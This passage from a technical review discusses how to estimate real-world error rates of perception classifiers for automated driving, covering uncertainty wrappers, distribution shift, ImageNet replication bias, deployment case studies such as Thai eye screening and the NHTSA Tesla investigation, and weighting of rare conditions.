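If a leaf contains no errors, its bound follows from the zero-failure formula of the first view. Bounding the error rate at 1% with 99% confidence requires $n$ independent cases such that $0.99^n \le 0.01$, so $n$ must be at least 459. One error among 459 cases would raise the bound to about 1.4%. A tree with 20 leaves would need 9,180 cases in total to reach a 1% bound in every leaf, even if the classifier made no errors. With 20 separate bounds at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 20%.

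Let $u$ be the bound for a leaf and $o$ the chance that the vehicle is out of scope. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* makes the worst-case assumption that the classifier is always wrong there. The probability of an error is then at most

$$u(1-o) + o.$$

With a bound of 1% and a 5% chance of being out of scope, this gives 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 5.95%. Most of the total comes from the scope estimate, so halving the leaf's bound would lower it only to about 5.5%, while halving the chance of being out of scope would lower it to about 3.5%.

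Kläs and colleagues use the same rule and extend it to components that warn the vehicle about doubtful outputs. If the component flags a share $d$ of the classifier's errors within the scope, their formula for the remaining unflagged errors is $u(1-o-d)+o$. The exact expression is $u(1-o)(1-d)+o$, so the published formula understates the remaining errors slightly, by $uod$. If the component in the example flags 30% of errors, the formula gives 5.65% and the exact expression 5.67%.

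Neither expression includes false alarms. A component that flagged every output would catch all the errors, but the vehicle would constantly have to slow down or stop. An engineer therefore also needs to know how many correct outputs the component flags.

### Experiments with wrappers

In the most detailed experiment, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) studied how to combine the results from the many images a car takes of the same sign as it approaches (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*). They took 1,307 image sequences from a German traffic-sign dataset and added artificial rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other defects, with settings drawn from historical weather data and street locations. They then tested the classifier on sequences of ten images.

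On single images the classifier was wrong 7.89% of the time. Taking a majority vote over all the images so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. It was harder to estimate how likely the vote was to be wrong. One simple method multiplies the error probabilities of the individual images, so two images with a 10% chance of error each give 1%. This is correct only if the errors are independent, but a dirty sign can cause the same error in every image.

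Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree information about the whole sequence, such as how many earlier outputs agreed with the current vote. They compared the methods by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted error probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output), so lower is better. "Overconfidence" is the part of the score due to error probabilities that were too low.

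| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, with the latest image's uncertainty | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Vote, multiplying the uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, taking the lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Vote, taking the highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, with the sequence wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Giving every vote the average error rate of 5.57% would produce a Brier score of 0.0557 × 0.9443 = 0.0526. The sequence wrapper's score is about a third lower, but taking the highest uncertainty gives a worse score than using the average error rate. For 65.9% of cases, the sequence wrapper could give an error bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. The single-image wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to only about half as many cases.

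Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth the jumps between leaves, testing them on pedestrians in a driving simulator. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the most promising on the Brier score, but they are slower and harder to interpret than a single tree. Gerber and colleagues also summarise a 2021 comparison of wrappers with deep ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks for each image. It concluded that wrappers are especially useful in imperfect conditions, such as when training data are limited.

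Another method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Developers use labelled data to choose how large the sets must be to contain the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues found that wrappers gave the most reliable uncertainty for single outputs, while combining wrappers with conformal prediction gave the best prediction sets.

The standard conformal guarantee holds on average across all cases. According to *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), a guarantee for each group of cases is much stronger but requires a separate calibration set for every group. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds the standard guarantee of little relevance when calibration sets are small, and proposes a guarantee that remains useful. Wrappers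 have the same difficulty, because dividing the calibration cases among more leaves puts fewer in each leaf.

We can also combine the estimates for separate situations into a field error rate. In the example from Germany, if 20% of field images fall in the rainy leaf and the rest in the dry one, the combined bound is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1.7% = 0.5%. If rain becomes twice as common, the bound rises to 0.8%. This is the weighted estimator of the first view, but the wrapper can count how often each leaf occurs in the field without labels.

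Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, extend this idea. They divide the ODD into situations, give each component a probabilistic guarantee for each situation, and update the guarantees with data from the field. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component processes real sensor data without controlling the vehicle. They combine the guarantees with estimates of how often each situation occurs. Updating a guarantee, however, requires knowing whether the component's outputs in the field were right.

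### Estimating inaccuracy from the distance between datasets

A GPS check can detect that a vehicle has left Germany, but not that the streets within Germany have changed. Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute that developed the wrapper, also uses a more general method called SafeML. It compares the distribution of data encountered in use with that of the training data. A large distance between the two suggests that the classifier is out of scope. The user has to decide how many images to compare and what distance is too large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes a systematic way to choose both, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes setting the threshold as a challenge.

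Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) replaces the threshold with a regression that converts distance into expected inaccuracy. To get data for traffic signs, the team artificially damaged half of the images in the German dataset. Three-quarters of the damaged images had one defect, such as blur, and three-quarters had another, such as fog, so half had both. The team then ran a classifier on 1,500 batches of 50 images.

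For each batch, they measured the share of wrong outputs and the distance from the training data. They calculated the distance from the activity in the network's second-to-last layer, reduced to the few components that explained at least 85% of its variation. Finally, they fitted a second-degree curve, which has the form

$$\text{expected inaccuracy} = a + b\,D + c\,D^2,$$

where $D$ is the distance. In use, the software measures $D$ for each new batch and reads the expected inaccuracy from the curve.

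The estimated inaccuracy was 0–11% on ten batches of traffic signs and 88–100% on photographs of house numbers. The true inaccuracy on house numbers is 100%, because a traffic-sign classifier has no correct answer for them. For a person detector trained on the COCO dataset, the estimates were 1–15% on COCO images and 43–47% on Cityscapes street scenes.

The Cityscapes result would be a better test, because the images do contain people whom the detector could find, but the team doesn't report how often the detector was wrong on them. The experiment shows that the distance separates the two datasets, not that 45% is an accurate estimate. Also, a curve fitted to blur and fog may not apply to a new city, where the images look different for other reasons.

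The method also evaluates batches rather than single predictions. One of the distances that Fraunhofer IESE suggests is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Replacing one image in a batch of 50 can change this distance by at most 0.02, while chance alone produces a distance of about 0.12 between 50 ordinary images and a large reference set. The effect of a single unfamiliar sign would therefore be indistinguishable from chance variation.

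### What the bounds inherit from the test data

The main objection to the fourth view is that a wrapper's bounds are only as good as the labelled test data they come from. Kläs and colleagues require the data for such bounds to be new to the model, representative of the scope and correctly labelled. SafeML also needs good data, and Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) assumes a comprehensive and representative dataset. An ordinary test score depends on largely the same conditions and is unreliable when they fail.

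Dependence between cases is a problem in the experiment on image sequences. Groß and colleagues calibrated the wrapper on 392 sequences, each with 28 combinations of artificial defects. With ten images per sequence, this makes 109,760 images but at most 392 different signs. If the classifier's errors depended only on the sign, 392 signs without an error would support a bound of about 1.7% at 99.9% confidence, instead of 0.72%. The errors also depend on the weather and other defects, so the right bound is probably between the two.

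Gaps in the data are harder to correct. The bound for a prediction is a bound on the average error rate of its leaf. Suppose the leaf for dry daylight has a bound of 0.2%, and the authorities introduce a new sign that the classifier always misclassifies. In dry daylight, the wrapper will report an uncertainty of at most 0.2% for every image of that sign, unless the scope check detects it. Engineers can make the leaves smaller by adding factors, but only factors that someone has thought of.

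### How the estimates hold up under shift

A wrapper's bounds stay valid when some conditions become more common, as long as the error rate within each leaf stays the same. If rain becomes more common, for example, more images fall into the rainy leaf and receive its higher bound. The experiment on image sequences doesn't test what happens when the error rate within a leaf changes, because the calibration and test images had the same kinds of artificial defects in the same proportions. The sequence wrapper's overconfidence of zero therefore applies only to those conditions.

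In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, calibrating the networks' confidence on test data did not make it reliable under distribution shift. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that conformal prediction may also lose its guarantee under shift unless developers extend it. Neither finding concerns wrappers directly, but a wrapper's bounds also depend on error rates measured before the shift.

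Novelty detectors, which look for unfamiliar inputs, are meant to catch such shifts. According to Kläs and colleagues, developers can use representative data from inside the scope to measure how often a detector raises a false alarm, but they have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs to measure how many it catches in the field. Kläs and colleagues recommend novelty detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to count them in a quantitative safety argument.

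They answer the main objection by including the known faults of the data in the calculation. In their example, a component may overlook a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. The developers test it on 100,000 images of stop signs and want 99.99% confidence. The table shows the highest acceptable upper bound on the classifier's failure rate, as calculated from the test results. Each row adds something to the rows above.

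| Included in the argument | Correct labels | 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% chance of being out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Warnings for 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS check that catches half of out-of-scope cases | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The last column assumes that every wrong label hides a real failure. This is the worst case of the earlier formula for label errors, where the true error rate equals the measured rate plus the share of wrong labels. With test results alone, the classifier must miss fewer than 149 of the 100,000 signs if the labels are correct, and fewer than 64 if 0.1% of the labels are wrong. Together, the warnings and the GPS check more than offset the chance of being out of scope.

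The calculation handles label errors well, because developers can estimate how often they occur by having several people label the same images. It is less convincing for gaps in the data, because Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't derive the chance of being out of scope from statistics alone and have to rely partly on expert judgement. Fleet data can show how often vehicles cross a border, but experts have to guess how often a vehicle will meet something that nobody has listed. The scope estimate accounts for 5 of the 5.95 percentage points in the earlier example, so the largest part of the total may have the least evidence.

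## Why accuracy falls on newly collected data

All four views start from error rates measured on a labelled test set, and those rates are often too low for newly collected data. The remedy depends on the cause. If the new data contain familiar conditions in different proportions, the tester can reweight the old results. If the model relies on shortcuts that stop working elsewhere, reweighting won't help unless the test set contains cases where they fail. If the people who built the new test set accidentally made it harder, their procedure caused most of the fall in accuracy. Researchers have debated these explanations mainly using ordinary photographs, because they can rebuild a photograph collection by its original procedure and see how the scores change.

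### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. Its makers gathered candidate images from sites such as Flickr and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this process in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took images uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, copied the original instructions, and had at least ten workers look at each image.

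An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it as showing its class. To build ImageNet-V2, the team mixed some original ImageNet images into the workers' tasks, estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in each class, and drew ten new images per class to match that distribution. The classifiers they tested lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the resulting 10,000 images.

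| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

Chance can't explain this drop, since the 95% interval for 10,000 images is at most one point either way. Later classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. If years of reusing the same test images had caused the drop, the later classifiers should have lost the most, because there had been more opportunity to adapt them to those images. The new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had trouble with images slightly harder than the original ones, though they couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every score by about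 the same amount.

They also built two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates, with these average results:

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The team checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet accuracy still varied by 14 points between them. That is about as much as it varied among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. In the team's similar experiment on CIFAR-10, people classified the new images that were hardest for the models about as accurately as the original images, which suggested that the models were at fault.

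### How noisy votes made the new images harder

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed why the matched set was harder than the original, although it was meant to be equally easy. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of what share of all workers would select an image, and two images with the same estimate can differ systematically if they come from different collections.

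Suppose there are two kinds of image. Any worker selects a clear image with 90% probability and a murky one with 50%. The original test set is 90% clear because its makers had already filtered it, while only 30% of the new candidates are clear. The team now compares images that got exactly 8 votes out of 10. A clear image gets 8 votes with probability 19.4% and a murky one with probability 4.4%. By Bayes' rule, the share of clear images among the new candidates with 8 votes is

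$$\frac{0.30\times 0.194}{0.30\times 0.194 + 0.70\times 0.044} = 65\%.$$

The same calculation for the original images gives 98%. Among images with 8 votes, a classifier that gets 85% of clear images and 45% of murky ones right would score 84% on the original images and 71% on the new ones. This apparent 13-point drop comes entirely from the larger share of murky images that passed the filter by chance. If the images had 32 votes out of 40 instead, more than 99% of each group would be clear, and the scores would differ by about 0.2 points.

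Engstrom and colleagues derived a general version. In it, each image gets $n$ votes, and the true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the candidate pool and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in the original set. The matched set is then a mixture in which a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ has the intended selection frequencies and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. If $\alpha+\beta=4$, about 29% of the matched set would in effect be unfiltered with ten votes per image, and about 9% with 40.

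To measure the bias in the real data, the second team collected 40 fresh votes for every ImageNet-V2 image and for a sample of the originals. Recht and colleagues had found average selection frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. The fresh votes gave 85.2% and 80.7%. Both figures rose, probably because the second team screened its workers. The order also reversed, as one would expect if the first votes had overstated the new images' selection frequencies relative to the originals.

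Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what accuracy would have been with properly matched images. Across their group of classifiers, accuracy had fallen by an average of 11.7 points. Reweighting the new images by the fresh votes reduced the fall to 5.7 points. Because 40 votes are still somewhat noisy, they corrected for the remaining bias in two ways. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one vote at a time, gave a fall of 4.6 points. Modelling the true selection frequencies directly gave a fall of 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. By that last estimate, mismatched selection frequencies account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

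They found the same bias in the first team's own votes. When they matched the images using five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from real differences between the images or from years of test reuse, and some of them could come from selection that the model leaves out. The original images passed the standards of two groups of workers several years apart, while the new ones passed only the later group's. Some workers are also stricter than others. The correction also weakens an earlier argument, because it lowers the slope of the line between old and new accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. Later classifiers may therefore have had no advantage on the new images, though there is still no sign that they did worse because of reuse.

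Both teams found that accuracy depends heavily on how readily people recognise the object, but they disagree about how the harder images got into the new set. The dependence itself is a concern for an engineer who wants a field error rate, because nobody filters the images from a vehicle's camera by how easily people can recognise the pedestrians in them.

This statistical bias can also affect road data. Suppose a tester uses software to estimate how much of each pedestrian is hidden, then matches test images to field images on that estimate. If the estimates are noisy and pedestrians are hidden more often in the field than in the test set, the matched test images will be easier than the field images they represent. The tester can reduce this bias by measuring more carefully how much of each pedestrian is hidden, but not by adding more images.

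### Old accuracy as a guide to new accuracy

The ranking of classifiers held when the test set changed from ImageNet's to ImageNet-V2, even before anyone corrected ImageNet-V2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test whether the same regularity held under many other kinds of shift. They converted accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, as in the agreement method, and fitted a straight line to the results for each pair of datasets. $R^2$ measures how well the line fits, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

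| Training and original test data | New test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
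| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and give every classifier a skill $s$. The classifier gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, which is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ is at most $s-\tau$, or that $Z+\tau$ is at most $s$. Since $Z+\tau$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, the classifier's accuracy is

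$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Writing this for two test sets and eliminating $s$ gives a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_2) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(a_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

For example, suppose both sets have $\sigma=1$ and the new images are half a unit harder. A classifier that scores 95% on the old set then scores 90% on the new one, and a classifier that scores 80% drops to 69%. The better classifier loses fewer points, even though the increase in difficulty is the same for both.

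The model assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard. If some classifiers struggle with dark images and others with unfamiliar backgrounds, darker data will reduce their accuracy by different amounts, and the classifiers' accuracies will not follow a line. Miller and colleagues derived a similar line from a different model, in which the shift changes the data in a random direction unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. That assumption also fails if the shift removes a clue that some classifiers depend on.

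Where the line holds, the model with the better test score will probably also do better under the new conditions. This helps testers choose between models and decide whether to keep working on the test score. The line alone doesn't give the field error rate. Testers need field labels to fit the line, unless they infer it from agreement between models, and with those labels they could test the new model directly. Each shift also has its own line, so one fitted to a new city can't be used for fog.

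Even a line that fits the data closely can be far off in predicting a very accurate classifier's error rate. If the line predicts 99% accuracy and the classifier lies 0.1 below it on the converted scale, its accuracy is about 98.7%. This gap is barely visible on a chart, but the classifier makes 30% more errors than predicted.

### Models trained on broader data

Pretraining, meaning training on another large dataset first, sometimes takes a model off the line relating accuracy on the old and new test sets. Miller and colleagues used this to investigate why accuracy falls on rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets. They applied classifiers trained only on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 images without further training, a procedure called zero-shot prediction. Nothing in these classifiers' training favoured the old test images over the new ones, and their accuracy still fell, but by less. Part of the usual fall therefore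 probably comes from models learning patterns peculiar to their training data, and part from the new images being harder for present methods, though not for people, who score about the same on both sets.

Current vision models learn from very large sets of captioned web images, and they handle changed images much better than the classifiers of 2019 did. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many image classifiers and found that these vision-language models held 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted data. The best of them reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best model pretrained on a large dataset without captions.

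*DINOv3* (2025) gives zero-shot scores for two models on ImageNet and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual places and from unusual angles. The text-aligned version of DINOv3 scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 80.5% on ObjectNet, while Google's SigLIP 2 scored 83.1% and 84.4%. SigLIP 2 therefore did slightly better on the images designed to be difficult than on the ordinary ones.

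These scores don't show that the problem has gone away. Researchers usually test on only the part of ObjectNet whose classes also occur in ImageNet, so a model has fewer wrong answers to choose from than on ImageNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes this reduced set as biased and builds a full version with all the classes. A model trained on a large part of the web may also have seen pictures much like those in a newly collected test set. Images from a vehicle's camera in a snowstorm are much rarer on the web than photographs of kitchen chairs.

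### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue samples and the new samples come from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary random noise added to the images, $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

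Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models that scored higher on the original data scored lower on new data. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, using ten random starting points for each network and one to ten passes through the data. Within a single network, more training tended to raise accuracy on the original hospitals and lower it on the new one. The changes on the original hospitals were small, but the pattern became obvious when the team added models deliberately trained to rely on different features.

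They also showed how earlier studies could have missed the downward trends, which disappeared when they plotted only the fully retrained models and mixed all ten networks together. They found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets. A team that always keeps the version with the best test score may therefore discard the version that would have worked best in the field.

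A model's accuracy can fall on newly collected data when it relies on a clue that helps in one place and misleads in another. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that many popular robustness tests contain no shift that would make such clues misleading, so the straight-line relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data partly results from researchers' choice of tests.

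Average accuracy can hide the problem even when a test set contains misleading cases. Suppose a classifier recognizes pedestrians partly by the stripes of a crossing, and 20% of field images show pedestrians away from any crossing.

| Invented accuracies | At a crossing (80%) | Elsewhere (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 60% | 84.0% |
| Version B | 94% | 50% | 85.2% |

Version B relies more on the stripes, which gives it the better overall score but also makes it miss more people who cross elsewhere. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used shifted datasets for groups of images like the ones in the third column. They found groups in which higher accuracy on the original data predicted lower accuracy on the new data, and such a group sometimes made up more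 than half of the shifted test set.

A program that searches for images with an inverse pattern will find some by chance, so the size of these groups isn't proof on its own. The images in each group also had something recognisable in common, which is better evidence. For road data, the line should therefore be checked separately within each important condition.

### Changing one thing at a time in driving data

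When a detector trained on one driving dataset is tested on another, the scenery, weather, sensor and labelling rules usually all change at once, so a comparison that changes only one of them is more informative.

Artificial damage is the easiest way to change only the image. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) added 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow, frost and blur, to the Cityscapes street images. The average precision of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on damaged ones, averaged across all kinds and strengths of damage. Because the road scenes and labels stayed the same, the whole fall came from how the detector handled the altered pixels. Part of it was avoidable, since also training the detector on images repainted in the style of various artworks raised its score on damaged images to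 about 17, with almost no loss on clean ones. Artificial fog does not reproduce the way real fog changes how people drive and walk.

Changing only the labels can have an even larger effect, as Penquitt and colleagues showed when they relabelled KITTI and evaluated detectors trained on the original labels. Someone who tested those detectors on new recordings labelled under the new rules might have attributed the effect of the labels to the new streets.

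Unfamiliar streets do hurt performance on their own, though. In the experiment by Poh and colleagues, driving models did worse on the same test scenes when their training data came from other places.

Switching to an entirely different dataset also changes the sensor. In *ST3D*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) trained a lidar detector called SECOND-IoU on different datasets and tested it on cars in the German dataset KITTI. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of their combined volume. The table gives average precision, along with the score after adjusting for the average size of German cars and the score for boxes viewed only from above.

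| Training data | Boxes in 3D | 3D, adjusted for car size | Viewed from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (Germany) | 73.5 | – | 83.3 |
| Waymo (United States) | 27.5 | 59.2 | 67.6 |
| nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) | 17.9 | 21.2 | 51.8 |

The detector trained on Waymo data found most of the cars, as the last column shows, despite its poor result. It drew boxes that were too big because American cars are larger on average. A box that is 13% too long, too wide and too high fails the 70% rule even if its centre is right, because the true box fills only 1/1.13³, or 69%, of it. Seen from above, the same box overlaps by 78% and passes. Adjusting for car size recovered about 69% of the loss and required only the average dimensions of cars in Germany.

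The same adjustment recovered only 6% of the loss for nuScenes. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams, while KITTI's has 64, so the detector had been trained on much sparser points. The different sensor is a likely reason, but the datasets also differ in streets and labelling, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

These falls also differ in their practical consequences. A planner may be able to handle cars that appear 13% too large, but not pedestrians who go undetected in fog. A drop in average precision from 73.5 to 27.5 does not distinguish between the two errors.

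### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Comparisons between datasets leave out much of what happens when people use a classifier. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In earlier tests on stored images, the system had performed about as well as specialists. The researchers watched and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 clinics in Thailand.

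In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low to grade. Many clinics couldn't darken the room enough for a good photograph. The system was designed to reject poor images rather than grade them unreliably, but patients whose images it rejected might have to travel to a specialist at another hospital.

This problem doesn't show up in a test set of gradable images, because someone has already removed the difficult inputs. If the classifier correctly classifies 95% of the images it accepts, it gives a correct answer for about 75% of all the images nurses take, a wrong answer for 4% and no answer for 21%. The field error rate therefore depends on how refusals are counted, and a hospital may reasonably count them differently from the developer.

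The refusals show that conditions in the clinics differed from those the system needed. They don't show that its accuracy fell on the images it accepted, because the team didn't compare its grades with the true state of patients' eyes. It is also unclear how many of the rejected images it would have graded correctly.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA acted after a 2021 Model Y using the system struck and killed a pedestrian, and three other incidents. The system includes software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

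In March 2026, NHTSA raised the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the agency was examining nine incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had since updated the warning software, which would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

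The latest published step is NHTSA's request for information, sent on 2 July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the trade site Electrek, Tesla had until 12 August to answer 24 questions or risk fines of up to $27,874 a day. The agency asked for test records and underlying data related to an internal Tesla document about radar, which the company stopped using in 2021. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, and as of late July it had done neither.

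The crashes are evidence that poor visibility can cause both the perception software and the software meant to detect its errors to fail. This matters for the fourth view, which relies on a vehicle detecting when its own outputs are doubtful. Glare and fog are also ordinary conditions that any tester would think to list, so the crashes can't be blamed on an unforeseeable event.

The crashes can't be turned into a field error rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many kilometres its customers drove using the system in glare, fog or dust. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. Crashes also depend on the driver, the warning and the planning software, so their number isn't a count of perception errors.

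Without Tesla's own test results, outsiders cannot tell whether its test sets had no examples of poor visibility, had too few, or revealed the weakness before any customer encountered it. Little of the evidence is public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

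## How rare and unseen conditions should count

Glare and fog make up a small share of most driving, so a classifier that fails in them can still have high average accuracy. Supporters of proportional sampling accept this because the average describes how the classifier performs in the field. Supporters of deliberate coverage want enough test images to measure accuracy in each condition separately.

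Suppose that 0.1% of the images a pedestrian classifier receives in the field show a tunnel exit in low sun. The classifier misclassifies 20% of these images and 1% of all others. Its field error rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 20% = 1.019%, only 0.019 percentage points higher than if it misclassified 1% of the tunnel exits too.

A random sample of 10,000 field images contains about ten tunnel exits in low sun. If the classifier gets two of the ten wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate in that condition runs from about 2.5% to 56%, so the tester can't distinguish a minor weakness from a condition in which the classifier usually fails. If the true error rate were 20%, the classifier would still get all ten right about one time in nine, and the tester would see no weakness. With 100 errors in 500 such images, the interval would narrow to about 17% to 24%.

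Ten images of tunnel exits are enough for estimating average accuracy. With 10,000 random images, the standard error is 0.10 points, five times what the tunnel exits contribute to the average. The tester therefore wouldn't see the average improve even if engineers fixed the weakness completely.

### Oversampling and then weighting

A single test set can measure both the error rate in a rare condition and the average error rate in the field. Suppose the tester takes 500 images of tunnel exits in low sun and 9,500 random images of other conditions. The classifier gets 100 of the 500 and 95 of the 9,500 wrong, an unweighted error rate of 1.95%. Tunnel exits in low sun make up 5% of the test set but only 0.1% of field images, so the tester gives each tunnel-exit image a weight of 0.1%/5% = 0.02 and each other image a weight of 99.9%/95% = 1.052. The weighted number of errors is then 101.9, or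 1.019% of 10,000. This test set gives the error rate at tunnel exits to within a few percentage points, and the standard error of the average is 0.102 points, compared with 0.100 for 10,000 random field images.

Collecting the 500 images by random sampling would take about 500,000 field images, so in practice testers search the recordings or send out a vehicle to film more. If the search program finds tunnel exits by their glare, it will favour the worst cases and the measured 20% will be too high. The images also need to come from many places. If the 500 images come from five drives of 100 frames each, and errors on the same drive have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as ten independent images, which is no more than the random sample contained.

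Oversampling tunnel exits can't reveal how common they are in the field, because the tester chose the number of images. If the classifier gets 20% of tunnel-exit images wrong and 1% of all others, its average error rate is 1% plus 19 percentage points times $w$, where $w$ is the share of field images taken at tunnel exits. Ten sightings in 10,000 random recordings are compatible with a share from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which puts the average error rate between 1.009% and 1.035%. That range is narrow, but the number of errors at tunnel exits is much less certain. In 10 million field images, it could be from about 1,000 to 3,700.

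Without random recordings, a tester can estimate how often tunnel exits and low sun occur together by multiplying the share of driving at tunnel exits by the share in low sun, but only if the two are independent. They are not independent if, for example, a road with a tunnel carries commuters east at sunrise. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that ISO 21448, the standard on hazards from inadequate performance, requires developers to account for such dependence when they use exposure to argue that a risk is low.

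### When some errors do more harm

An error rate counts a needless slowdown and a missed pedestrian at motorway speed equally. Risk doesn't. De Gelder (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its extent, and Wiesbrock multiplies the two. If an error in stratum $h$ does harm $c_h$ on average, the expected harm per input is

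$$H = \sum_h w_h\,e_h\,c_h.$$

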